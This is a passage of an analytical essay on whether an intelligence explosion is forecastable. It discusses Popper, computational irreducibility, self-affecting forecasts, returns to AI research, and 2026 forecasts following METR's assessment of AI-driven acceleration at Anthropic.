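Such limits are real, but they don't show that people are already close to them. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* makes this reply to Lawrence, citing a forecasting contest in which the best participants predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. Better forecasters can therefore predict events further ahead, even if nobody can predict very far.

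The most promising method probably combines emulation with extrapolation. The laboratory could emulate the first few generations exactly, measure the gains, fit a curve to them, and stop before the AI became dangerous. However, early gains may not predict later ones. For example, the transferred hyperagents' large early lead almost disappeared in a longer run.

### Popper and the knowledge of tomorrow

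The philosopher Karl Popper thought that logic itself ruled out forecasts of this kind. His target was historicism, his word for theories, such as Marxism, that claim to predict history from scientific laws. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes the argument from his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
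2. We can't predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we can't predict the future course of history.
4. So no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for predicting history.
5. So historicism has a mistaken aim, and it collapses.

The argument depends almost entirely on its second step. The blogger suggests that if somebody in 1957 had known exactly how the internet would work, the internet would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper found this kind of reasoning convincing but didn't call it a proof. He said he had proved separately that no scientist or calculating machine "can possibly predict, by scientific methods, its own future results".

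Popper limited his conclusion to history to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences it. He did not object to economists predicting that a certain tax will raise certain prices. His conclusion does apply to an intelligence explosion, because it is almost entirely a growth of knowledge.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's result follows from how he defines "future knowledge". If the term means what people will know later and don't know now, then nobody knows it now. Similarly, a professor could truthfully tell students that they can't know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to, but that doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The article accepts that the future probably holds discoveries nobody has anticipated, but it treats this as a reasonable inference from the past rather than a truth of logic.

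The same article mentions another reply that matters more here, which is that people can foresee discoveries in outline. At the start of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build it. Similarly, "Within ten years, somebody will find a learning method that needs a tenth of the data" is a forecast about knowledge that could be right, even though nobody could use it to train a model. Popper's argument works against anyone who claims to know what a seed AI will discover, but it has little force against someone who says only that the AI will discover a lot.

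That person still needs a reason, though, and Popper also had views about what counts as one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that science mostly makes conditional predictions, such as "if X happens, Y will happen". Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally only because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive. A seed AI in a sealed computer would be isolated, but it would hardly be stable or repetitive.

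Popper also distinguished laws from trends. A law holds everywhere, whereas a trend can stop when the conditions behind it change. Suppose AI systems have doubled some ability every year for ten years, with human researchers doing the work. An intelligence explosion would change the conditions behind this trend by replacing the researchers. The trend might then speed up or stop, and we can't tell which from the ten years of data.

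Lagerspetz (2004), in *Predictability and the growth of knowledge*, defends Popper against some of his critics but finds a weak form of historicism in Popper's own argument. The argument's first step does look a little historicist, since it assumes that knowledge will keep shaping history as it has so far.

### Processes without shortcuts

Popper's argument is about knowledge, but the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram reached a similar conclusion by studying very simple programs called cellular automata. The simplest kind has a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, each cell's new colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a new colour to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

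Some of these rules are easy to predict. If a cell turns black whenever it or a neighbour is black, one black cell grows into a solid stripe, and we can work out that the stripe will be 2,000,001 cells wide after a million steps without running them. Other rules, such as rule 30, produce patterns that look random, and nobody knows a shortcut for predicting them. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) gives the usual definition, that an automaton is computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its state after n steps is to carry out all n steps. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram says slightly more loosely that predicting such a system takes "almost as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself".

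If a seed AI's research were irreducible, the first half of the dilemma would hold, and nobody could learn exactly what the AI would discover without doing about as much work as the AI. A faster computer would help, because irreducibility sets a minimum number of steps but doesn't limit how fast they can be run. A machine 100 times as fast could show in a year what the AI would do in a century. But it would do this by running the AI, so its owners would have a seed AI 100 times as fast.

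Some processes are irreducible, but that doesn't prove that AI research is. Wolfram argues that practically every system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple is irreducible, but he derives this from his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which is a broad hypothesis and not a theorem. Even among the 256 simple rules, Israeli and Goldenfeld know of only one, rule 110, that has been proved irreducible (*On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*). *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) reports work suggesting that irreducibility can depend on how one represents a problem, so a process with no shortcut in one description might have one in another.

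### What survives at a coarser scale

Israeli and Goldenfeld wanted to know whether an irreducible system could still be predictable in outline. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single value, and looked for a simpler rule that would predict the blocks. To count as a success, the simpler rule had to pass this test for every starting row:

simplify(run the original for N × t steps) = run the simpler rule for t steps on simplify(the start)

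Here N is the number of cells in a block. Rule 146, for example, produces a complicated, random-looking pattern. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of three and coloured a block black only if all three of its cells were black. The blocks then follow rule 128, in which a cell stays black only if it and both neighbours are black, so black stretches shrink from both ends. A stretch of nine black blocks in an otherwise white row shrinks to seven, five, three, one and then none. These five steps correspond to 15 steps of rule 146, after which no block is completely black. This forecast is exactly right and takes a few seconds on paper, but it leaves out almost everything else about the pattern.

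They simplified 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 30 was among the 16 failures, and they didn't know whether the failures came from limited computing power or something deeper.

They found that in rule 110, the pattern white-black-white-black-white can appear in the starting row but never afterwards. This is a true prediction about an irreducible system, but it's almost worthless, and they call it trivial themselves. A forecast that an AI laboratory will still use electricity in 2040 would be similarly uninformative. We need a coarse feature that is both predictable and interesting, and there's no guarantee that one exists.

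In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram argues that AI can't predict the outcome of an irreducible process without working through its steps, any more than we can. But he says such a process always has "pockets of computational reducibility", features that take little work to predict. Scientists study these features.

A small office contains roughly 10²⁷ air molecules, and according to *Prediction* (2010), nobody can predict where any of them will be after a few collisions. Yet a cheap thermostat can control the temperature, because the irregularities of so many molecules average out.

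Discoveries might average out as well. Suppose 10,000 AI researchers each have a 1% chance of finding a small improvement in any month. They find about 100 a month, usually between 80 and 120, although nobody can predict who will find what. Suppose instead that progress depends on rare, big ideas, and ten teams each have a 10% chance of having one in a given month. They average one a month, but in about a third of months they find nothing. Total progress is therefore easier to forecast if Hanson is right that it comes from thousands of small insights.

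This calculation treats the discoveries as independent, but in an intelligence explosion each one would make the next more likely, so a lucky find in the first month could bring all the later ones forward. The neutrons in a reactor also multiply, but their total is still very regular because there are trillions of them and they are all the same. An explosion that started with a handful of important ideas would be much less regular at the beginning, when a forecast would be most useful.

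### Would a greater intelligence simulate more or less?

A predictor far more intelligent than any human might overcome these problems. The forum post *Dreams of AIXI* argues that it would do so by brute force, as AIXI does when it runs every program that fits its observations. The post concludes that simulation is the core of intelligence, and that as future minds become more intelligent, they will simulate the world in increasing detail until their simulations contain conscious inhabitants.

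One reader thought the opposite. He expected simulation to become almost obsolete after an intelligence explosion, because a sufficiently good programmer can know what a program does without running it. He had written a one-line program to add up a list of numbers, had never run it, and offered $10 to anyone who could find an input that would break it. Another reader found one, apparently a list that loops back on itself, also without running the program. This shows that a confident expert can misjudge even a very short program, but the first reader took it as support for his view, since both of them had learned about the program by thinking.

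The post's author replied that no general method simpler and faster than the program itself can predict the output of an arbitrary program. Rice's theorem, a standard result in computer science, similarly implies that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has some interesting property, such as adding lists properly. Determining whether a program would start an intelligence explosion is presumably at least as difficult.

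But the theorem is about all programs at once. The reader answered that programmers choose programs they can understand rather than picking them at random, and that chip designers already prove some facts about their circuits without testing every case. Someone who commissions a chess program wants to know only a few things about it, such as whether it obeys the rules and usually wins.

They were partly talking about different things, since one meant a system's complete behaviour and the other meant its useful properties. How much analysis can predict about an AI depends largely on how people make it. A Gödel machine comes with axioms about itself, so somebody could prove certain things about it in advance, though perhaps not how many useful rewrites it would find. Nobody designed the weights of a neural network to be understood, and researchers still have to run a new model to answer most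 questions about it. An intelligence explosion that relied on deep learning would therefore be hard to predict by analysis alone.

Another commenter objected that our universe isn't large enough for AIXI's method. The number of programs grows exponentially with their length, while the matter and time available for running them are limited. If that's right, a superintelligence would have to use shortcuts for nearly everything, as people do, and its forecasts would be better than ours but not exact.

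### Running ahead of an equal

Another forum discussion began with a proposal to have a seed AI simulate the whole Earth over several decades, many times with small random differences, so that a team of people could pick the future they liked best. A critic replied that the AI couldn't simulate any future that contained itself or another AI of similar intelligence, because it would have to run that AI faster than real time. If the AI kept improving, it would even have to run its more intelligent successor. The AI could restrict itself to futures in which it shut down after making the forecast. But in many of those, somebody would eventually switch on a different AI, and the simulation would have to stop at what the critic called a "simulation event horizon".

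One reply is that an AI using only 1% of its hardware could run 99 copies of itself on the rest. This is correct, and if one copy's work could be split neatly across that hardware, the AI could perhaps run that copy 99 times as fast. So equal intelligence doesn't by itself rule out prediction, which depends on how much computing power the predictor has compared with the systems it emulates.

The predictor quickly loses that advantage if its rival is growing. Suppose the predictor has 100 computers and the rival starts with one, but doubles its computers every month. In its first month, the predictor can emulate more than six months of the rival's work. In its second month, it can emulate only about one more, because each month of the rival's work takes twice as much computing as the one before. Near the end of the tenth month, the real rival overtakes the emulation, when each side has done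 about 1,000 computer-months of work. A predictor with 1,000 computers would stay ahead for less than four months longer.

The critic later said he had partly confused emulation with simulation in his first comment. People simulate a future that includes themselves all the time, for instance when they plan a holiday, and they do it far faster than real time because they leave out almost everything. Barring exotic physics, a system can't emulate itself, or something that contains it, faster than real time. This argument, too, limits only exact forecasts, not coarse ones.

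### Why no predictor can fully predict itself

A short argument shows that no predictor can be right about everything. Imagine a machine with a lamp. It asks the predictor whether the lamp will be on at noon, waits for the answer, and then does the opposite. The predictor can know every wire in the machine and it will still be wrong. (It could whisper its forecast to somebody else and be right, as long as the machine didn't hear.)

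Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, proves something stronger, which doesn't need a contrary machine. He describes a predictor by two functions of the universe's whole history, u. X(u) is the way somebody sets the predictor up, including the question, and Y(u) is its answer, with 1 for yes and −1 for no. Let Γ(u) be the thing to predict, such as tomorrow's weather. The predictor "infers" Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is some setup x that guarantees a correct answer:

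whenever X(u) = x, Y(u) = 1 if Γ(u) = γ, and Y(u) = −1 otherwise

Now suppose Γ is the predictor's own answer, Y, and we ask the predictor whether that answer will be no. A correct reply would require Y = −Y, which is impossible because Y is either 1 or −1. So every predictor has something it can't infer.

The proof makes no assumptions about physics or computing power. It applies even to a predictor that can do things no computer can, and to one that answers after the event. Adding a second predictor for the questions the first can't answer doesn't help, even with a third to choose between them, because the combination counts as a single predictor and there is still a question it can't answer.

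A second theorem is that two predictors can't both infer each other if the choice of setup for one doesn't restrict the choice for the other. Suppose we ask Bob whether Alice is thinking "yes", and ask Alice whether Bob is *not* thinking "yes". Their answers match if Bob is right and differ if Alice is right, so they can't both be right. In any group of such predictors, then, at most one can infer all the rest. If several companies each built an AI to forecast what the others' AIs would conclude, at least some of the companies would have no guarantee that their forecasts were correct.

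The theorems rule out a predictor that is guaranteed to be right about every question, but not one that is right 99% of the time about the questions people actually ask. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) similarly describes his results as showing "in a limited sense" that even a perfect calculator can fail to predict the future. The biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing Popper's *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books, also accepted only that a calculator can't predict its own future with certainty. Whether an intelligence explosion will happen by 2040 isn't normally a question about the predictor's own answer, but it becomes one if the answer affects what people do.

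### Forecasts that change what they predict

A convincing forecast of an intelligence explosion would probably affect whether it came true. Governments might respond by restricting AI research, making the explosion less likely, or investors might put more money into the research, making it more likely.

This doesn't always make accurate forecasting impossible. Wolpert rejects the claim that a prediction can't take account of the effect of announcing it, and points out that engineers' control systems do so routinely. Suppose that if a respected forecaster announces a probability p of an explosion within ten years, the true probability becomes:

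true probability = 0.8 − 0.6p

Without any alarm, the probability would be 80%. If the forecaster announces 80%, the resulting restrictions reduce it to 32%, so the forecast is wrong. A forecast of 50% is correct, because the restrictions that follow reduce the probability to 50%. At least one self-consistent forecast exists whenever the public's response varies smoothly with the announced probability.

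A sudden response can remove it. Suppose a law bans advanced AI research as soon as the official forecast passes 50%, and that the true probability is 10% with the ban and 90% without it. Any announcement above 50% is then far too high, and any other announcement is far too low. The forecaster is in the same position as the predictor with the lamp. (These numbers are invented, but a law of roughly this kind isn't hard to imagine.)

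The more detailed a forecast is, the more it can change the events it predicts. A forecast that an AI will discover a much better learning algorithm in 2035 might attract some investment. If the forecast included the algorithm itself, people could use the algorithm this year, and the date would be wrong. An exact simulation of a seed AI produces forecasts with this level of detail. Its owners could keep the results secret, but then the forecasts couldn't warn anyone else.

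### Vinge's wall and the chess player

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge is the best-known source for the idea that nobody can see past the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. In a 1993 essay, he described this arrival as a point where our old models stop working, and wrote that science-fiction writers were the first to feel it, as "an opaque wall across the future". Writers can't invent the plans of a character much more intelligent than they are.

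In the same essay, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. So he thought people could roughly predict when the event would happen, but not what would follow it.

Yudkowsky named this kind of ignorance Vingean uncertainty. In his example, an amateur chess player becomes less able to predict an opponent's moves as the opponent gets stronger, but more confident that the opponent will win. Predicting the moves is separate from predicting the result. Suppose the amateur assigns well-calibrated probabilities to a grandmaster's possible moves. A program that picked moves at random with those probabilities would play badly and lose to the grandmaster, although its moves would be no easier for the amateur to predict. The amateur is confident in the grandmaster because he knows that the grandmaster chooses moves in order to win.

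It also depends on knowing that the grandmaster wants to win, having a record of past games, and knowing that chess leaves plenty of room for skill. In noughts and crosses, a superhuman player can't beat a careful child, because correct play by both sides always ends in a draw. "The stronger player will win" is therefore a good forecast in chess but a bad one in noughts and crosses.

Each of these facts is in doubt for the first intelligence explosion. An AI might be much better than people at designing AI and still find that few large improvements were left, which is the noughts-and-crosses case. There would be no record of earlier cases. And if Salib is right, an AI might not want to build anything better than itself. Yudkowsky's reply is a good answer to the claim that we can know nothing about a more intelligent system. It gives us good grounds to expect that a superintelligence would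 get what it wanted in a world with room for skill, but it doesn't show whether self-improvement offers that room.

### Which features anyone could forecast

People who ask whether an intelligence explosion is predictable may mean whether it will occur, when it will start, how fast it will go, or what it will produce. Speed is slightly more predictable than it seems, because a forecaster can sometimes set an upper limit without knowing what the AI systems will discover. If each generation of AI needs a training run of at least three months, there can be at most four generations a year, however capable they are. That limit holds until a generation finds a way to improve without a new training run.

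| Feature | How well anyone could forecast it | What simulation can add | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | As a probability | An exact simulation can show that a particular AI gets stuck; a coarse model can turn measured gains into an estimate | A "yes" from an exact simulation is already the first instance |
| Timing | As a wide range of dates | A coarse model can show which measurements would narrow the range | Small errors matter near the threshold, and the announcement may move the date |
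| Speed | Upper limits more easily than actual rates | A coarse model can work out the growth that follows from given gains and generation times | Later gains and generation times may be unlike the early ones |
| Content | In broad outline, such as "it will learn from less data" | An exact simulation can produce the actual designs | Knowing a discovery in full means already having it |

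## What forecasts of an unprecedented event rest on

Nobody has seen an intelligence explosion, so forecasters can't count past cases the way an insurer counts house fires. They have to measure something else that has happened and assume it is a good guide. Some start from how productive AI research has been, some from earlier jumps in economic growth, and others ask well-informed people.

### The returns to AI research

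The most explicit forecasts come from models with a few measurable numbers. One example is *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The paper considers what would happen once AI systems did all the research at AI companies. If better software could then make progress rapid and accelerating, without more or better chips, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

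The answer depends mostly on one number, the returns to research:

returns = doublings of software efficiency ÷ doublings of total research effort

Software efficiency is how much AI a company gets from a fixed amount of computing. Total research effort is all the work that researchers have done so far. As in the models that Ord describes, greater efficiency also means more AI researchers. If returns are above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles the number of researchers, who then finish the next doubling sooner. If returns are below 1, every doubling takes longer than the one before. (In the notation of Ord's equation, returns are λ ÷ β, so they are above 1 exactly when growth is faster than exponential.)

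To estimate returns, researchers look for a field where they can measure both quantities. Suppose the total work done on image recognition grows 8-fold (three doublings) while the computing needed to reach a given accuracy falls to a sixteenth (four doublings of efficiency). Returns are then 4 ÷ 3, or about 1.3.

These figures are invented, but Epoch AI's real estimates, which Forethought cites, range from 0.8 to 3.5 across several areas of AI. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden adjusted for various factors, including progress other than efficiency, and arrived at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

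That range is extremely wide in practice. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes three months, researchers never duplicate each other's work, and returns stay constant. Ten doublings, or roughly a 1,000-fold improvement, would then take between eight months and several thousand years:

| Returns | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
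| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | About 4,500 years |
| 1 | The same | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | About 19 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long | Under 8 months |

Forethought accordingly puts the chance that software progress would accelerate by itself at only about 50%.

### What if past returns don't carry over?

Even a precise estimate of past returns might not apply once AI does the research, partly because companies were buying far more chips while those past improvements happened. Some of the progress that the estimates credit to researchers may have come from bigger experiments, and in a software explosion the supply of chips stays roughly fixed.

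How much this matters depends on whether research labour can replace computing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) measures this with a standard tool from economics, the elasticity of substitution. Suppose computing and labour start out equally important, and a company multiplies its research labour by 1,000 without buying any chips. If the elasticity is 2, research output rises about 266-fold. If it is 0.5, output less than doubles, because there are too few chips for the added labour to use.

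An explosion requires an elasticity above 1, and improvement must also outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The paper's baseline model gives an elasticity above 1, but a second version, which accounts for the growing size of leading models, gives one below 1. Both versions use data from AI companies, so their disagreement leaves a serious gap in the case for a software explosion, though it doesn't refute it.

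Returns could also fall as the best ideas run out. Forethought guesses that software could become about 10¹² times as efficient before it reached physical limits. About 10⁵ of that would make AI learn as efficiently as people do. The remaining 10⁷ would take AI beyond human efficiency, a range with no past data. If returns were 1.2 at first and dropped to 0.9 after a few years, progress would speed up and then slow down. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a rapid software explosion fades after a 1,000-fold gain.

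### Three feedback loops and their delays

Better software is only one way for AI to improve AI. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops, which differ in what AI has to take over and in how long one improvement takes to lead to another.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth in effective computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All research at AI companies | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | 10¹²-fold |
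| Chip technology | All research on computing hardware | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | About 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | All the labour of building and running chip factories | Years to build new factories | About 80% | 10⁵-fold, using energy available on Earth |

The loops would probably start with software, then chip research, then chip production. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies can watch their own researchers at work. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the expertise passes informally between specialists and experiments happen in the physical world. Chip production also needs good robots.

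The slower loops are more likely to accelerate. In the past, each doubling of research on computer hardware produced roughly five doublings of computing per dollar, so returns could fall a long way before dropping below 1. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, unless raw materials become scarce, and any improvement in the robots adds to that output.

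A failed software explosion would not settle whether an intelligence explosion is possible. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% when the first two loops work together and about 90% when all three do. These are rough judgements that leave out regulation, war and other human interference. An explosion that depended on new factories might also continue at about the 2020 to 2024 pace of progress for years before it became fast.

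### Which precedents count

Another way to forecast something new is to assume that it will resemble a group of similar past events, called a reference class. Hanson's reference class is past jumps in economic growth. By his rough estimates, the forager economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 900 and the industrial economy every 15. Growth therefore became nearly 280 times as fast with farming, and 60 times as fast again with industry. If AI brought a jump of similar size, the world economy would double every three weeks to three months.

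Estimates of when another economic transition like farming or industry might happen depend on whether we measure time in years or in doublings of the economy. There have been two such transitions in about two million years, which suggests a chance of around 0.01% in any given century. Measured in doublings, the next one looks much closer. The forager economy doubled about eight times before farming arrived, and the farming economy about eleven times before industry. The industrial economy has doubled roughly seven times since 1800, so another transition might be due within 15 to 60 years. Two transitions are far too few for us to know which measure is better.

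Yudkowsky rejects the whole reference class. He cites the economist Robert Lucas's warning that a statistical pattern can break down when the behaviour behind it changes. In all of Hanson's eras, human brains did the thinking, at about the same speed. An intelligence explosion would change that, so Yudkowsky prefers to look at how our ancestors' brains evolved. Hanson replied that a new theory about minds, which nobody has tested on ordinary cases, deserves less trust than categories that economists already use.

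Yudkowsky's objection is a real reason to expect the old pattern of growth to fail, but it doesn't provide a new pattern for predicting dates. Hanson's categories have a good record of explaining ordinary economies, but a much shorter record of predicting new eras. Still, growth has already become much faster twice, so it is hard to argue that it can never do so again.

### Asking people

Surveys avoid choosing a single model, because each person can weigh the evidence however they like. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports on a panel polled in April and May. It included AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record of predicting all sorts of events. They estimated when there would be a commercial AI that met two conditions:

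- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. However, these dates assume that the milestone comes before 2100, and specifically that most of the panel will agree by then that it has come. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Multiplying the answers gives only about a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until some time between 2050 and 2065. (This is approximate, because it combines medians from separate questions.)

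On average, the panel's experts also gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to that of electricity, 24% to that of agriculture, and 11% to that of the rise of humans. They took precedents like Hanson's seriously, but most thought a smaller one more likely.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a much earlier date for a different event. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he estimated a more than 60% chance that AI research with no human involvement would happen by the end of 2028. His standard is an AI that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". He also gave a 30% chance by 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

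The panel's AI would have to be an excellent lawyer, accountant and history teacher at an affordable price, while Clark's would need to master only one line of work and could be very expensive. Neither event is an intelligence explosion. Even if an AI built its own successor without help, that successor could be barely any better.

Still, different definitions explain only part of the disagreement. If AI could do all AI research by 2028, and returns were comfortably above 1, it would probably not need another 22 years to learn other jobs, such as accountancy. Anyone who accepts both dates has to expect a long delay between them. Reed's argument that most jobs offer AI nothing suitable to practise on might account for a delay, but two decades seems a lot for it to explain.

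Clark may know more about AI research than most of the panel, though he says he relied on public information. He also co-founded a company that benefits when people believe AI is advancing quickly, although he describes his conclusion as reluctant. The best response to such a conflict of interest is to check the evidence.

### A report that moved the forecasts

Better evidence came in November from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

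METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. Faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate is quite uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and Lorica notes that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the tasks have clear answers, which are the easiest kind for AI to practise. Outsiders can't check the strongest evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying the material could help competitors. The report is still much better evidence than a company's description of itself.

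Several forecasters changed their minds within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict when a "superhuman AI researcher" will exist, which is roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, had given even odds that this would happen before 2029. By 10 November, everyone in the group thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed progress.

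They read the report as implying that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) Even under the most aggressive version of their model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gave a date by the end of 2027. Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it had automated gave late 2027. The model runs that matched the 1.7 figure had a median date of February 2027.

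The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely heavily on recent data from one company. If Anthropic just had an unusually good year, several of them would be wrong together. The last method also uses a model that had just failed to predict the evidence. Lifland and his co-authors acknowledge this and discuss what might have gone wrong, but reach no firm conclusion.

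Others changed their forecasts less. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the baseline. The podcaster Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects superintelligence by 2030, having thought earlier in the year that it was most of a decade away. There are still sceptics. The futurist Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, argued against a fast takeoff in September, before the report came out.

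| Forecaster | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical work | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI could build its own successor without people | Over 60% by the end of 2028 |
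| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | A company would choose AI researchers over the best human ones | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI is at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |

The panel answered about six months before METR published its report, so some of the gap between the panel and the later forecasters may come from newer evidence. Some of it probably comes from selection, since people who write about an imminent explosion tend to expect one.

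### How earlier forecasts turned out

Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and he was wrong. In 1996 Yudkowsky, then a teenager, predicted the singularity for 2021, a forecast he later disowned. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 for greater-than-human intelligence has four years left and could still be right, although a 25-year range isn't a very demanding test.

These are a few famous predictions by enthusiasts, not a representative sample. But they show that clever people who thought hard about the subject could be wrong by decades, and that a specific date deserves little trust without a method behind it.

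More recent forecasts are easier to grade because they include intermediate steps. In 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and later revised this to about 75%. By November, however, their group calculated that the speedup from AI, the measure that matters most for an explosion, was five months ahead of the scenario, so they seem to have underestimated it.

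Their dates have also moved a lot. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. It's reasonable to change a forecast when the evidence changes, but swings of more than a year suggest that the evidence only loosely constrains any single date.

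Panels of experts have made the opposite mistake to Good's, at least on benchmarks. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey from late 2025 about a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. (That was only five problems out of 15, so luck may have played some part.)

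The same thing happened with time horizons, METR's measure of the longest software tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete at a set success rate. In spring 2026, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% success would be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

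Enthusiasts have tended to predict the event itself too early, while panels have expected AI to reach particular test scores later than it did. Both errors could happen again, because AI can do much better on tests than people expect and still take years to replace a researcher. The panels' record is a good reason to think 2050 may be too late a forecast, but it doesn't show how much too late.

### Signs that would come before an explosion

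A faster pace of progress is the most obvious sign of an intelligence explosion, but one speedup isn't enough. Forethought expects progress to jump when AI takes over a lot of research, whether or not the pace keeps rising afterwards. If returns are below 1, the pace then falls back. We would need repeated measurements showing that it kept rising after the jump.

Lifland and colleagues also consider a figure of 1.2 for the speedup from AI in May 2026, compared with 1.7 in November. If both figures are right and the speedup keeps rising by the same amount every six months, it will be 2.2 by May 2027. If instead the part above 1 keeps multiplying by the same factor, the speedup will be nearly 3.5. A measurement next spring could probably distinguish these two patterns, though it would need to be more precise than this year's. A figure still near 1.7 would count against both.

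Shrinking generation times would be stronger evidence, because Ord showed that growth can't run away unless they shrink. If a company began producing clearly better models every month, then every week, without spending more on each, that would be hard to explain unless the loop was speeding up. Release dates are public but a poor substitute, since a company may hold a model back for safety or rush one out to beat a rival. Someone with inside access would need to record when each model began contributing to the next.

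Knowing how returns to research are changing would also help. If a company's AI systems do twice as much research each quarter but the gains stay the same size, ideas are getting harder to find about as fast as the AI improves. Estimating this requires figures for research effort, computing and progress together, and companies keep most of these secret.

Measures of how much work AI can do are easier to get, but each has a weakness. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon would amount to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would. They prefer to track "uplift", how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. That usually means surveying the programmers. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) considered such a survey weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were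 coarse, and people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them.

| Sign | Who measures it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Progress keeps speeding up | METR, with access to Anthropic's data; Anthropic itself | One-off jumps; tasks with unusually clear answers |
| Generation times shrink | Companies, privately; outsiders from release dates | Releases follow commercial and safety decisions |
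| Returns stay above 1 | Forethought and Epoch AI, from past data | Growth in computing can pass for good ideas |
| AI completes longer tasks | METR | Nobody knows what length would be enough |
| Researchers get more done | Companies, by asking staff | People misjudge their own speedup |
| People step in less often | OpenAI and Anthropic | The remaining steps may be the hardest |

Some of these measurements may soon stop working. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. People will need the measurements most when AI is improving fastest.

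Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as overall progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. At the start of November, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks it already has. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

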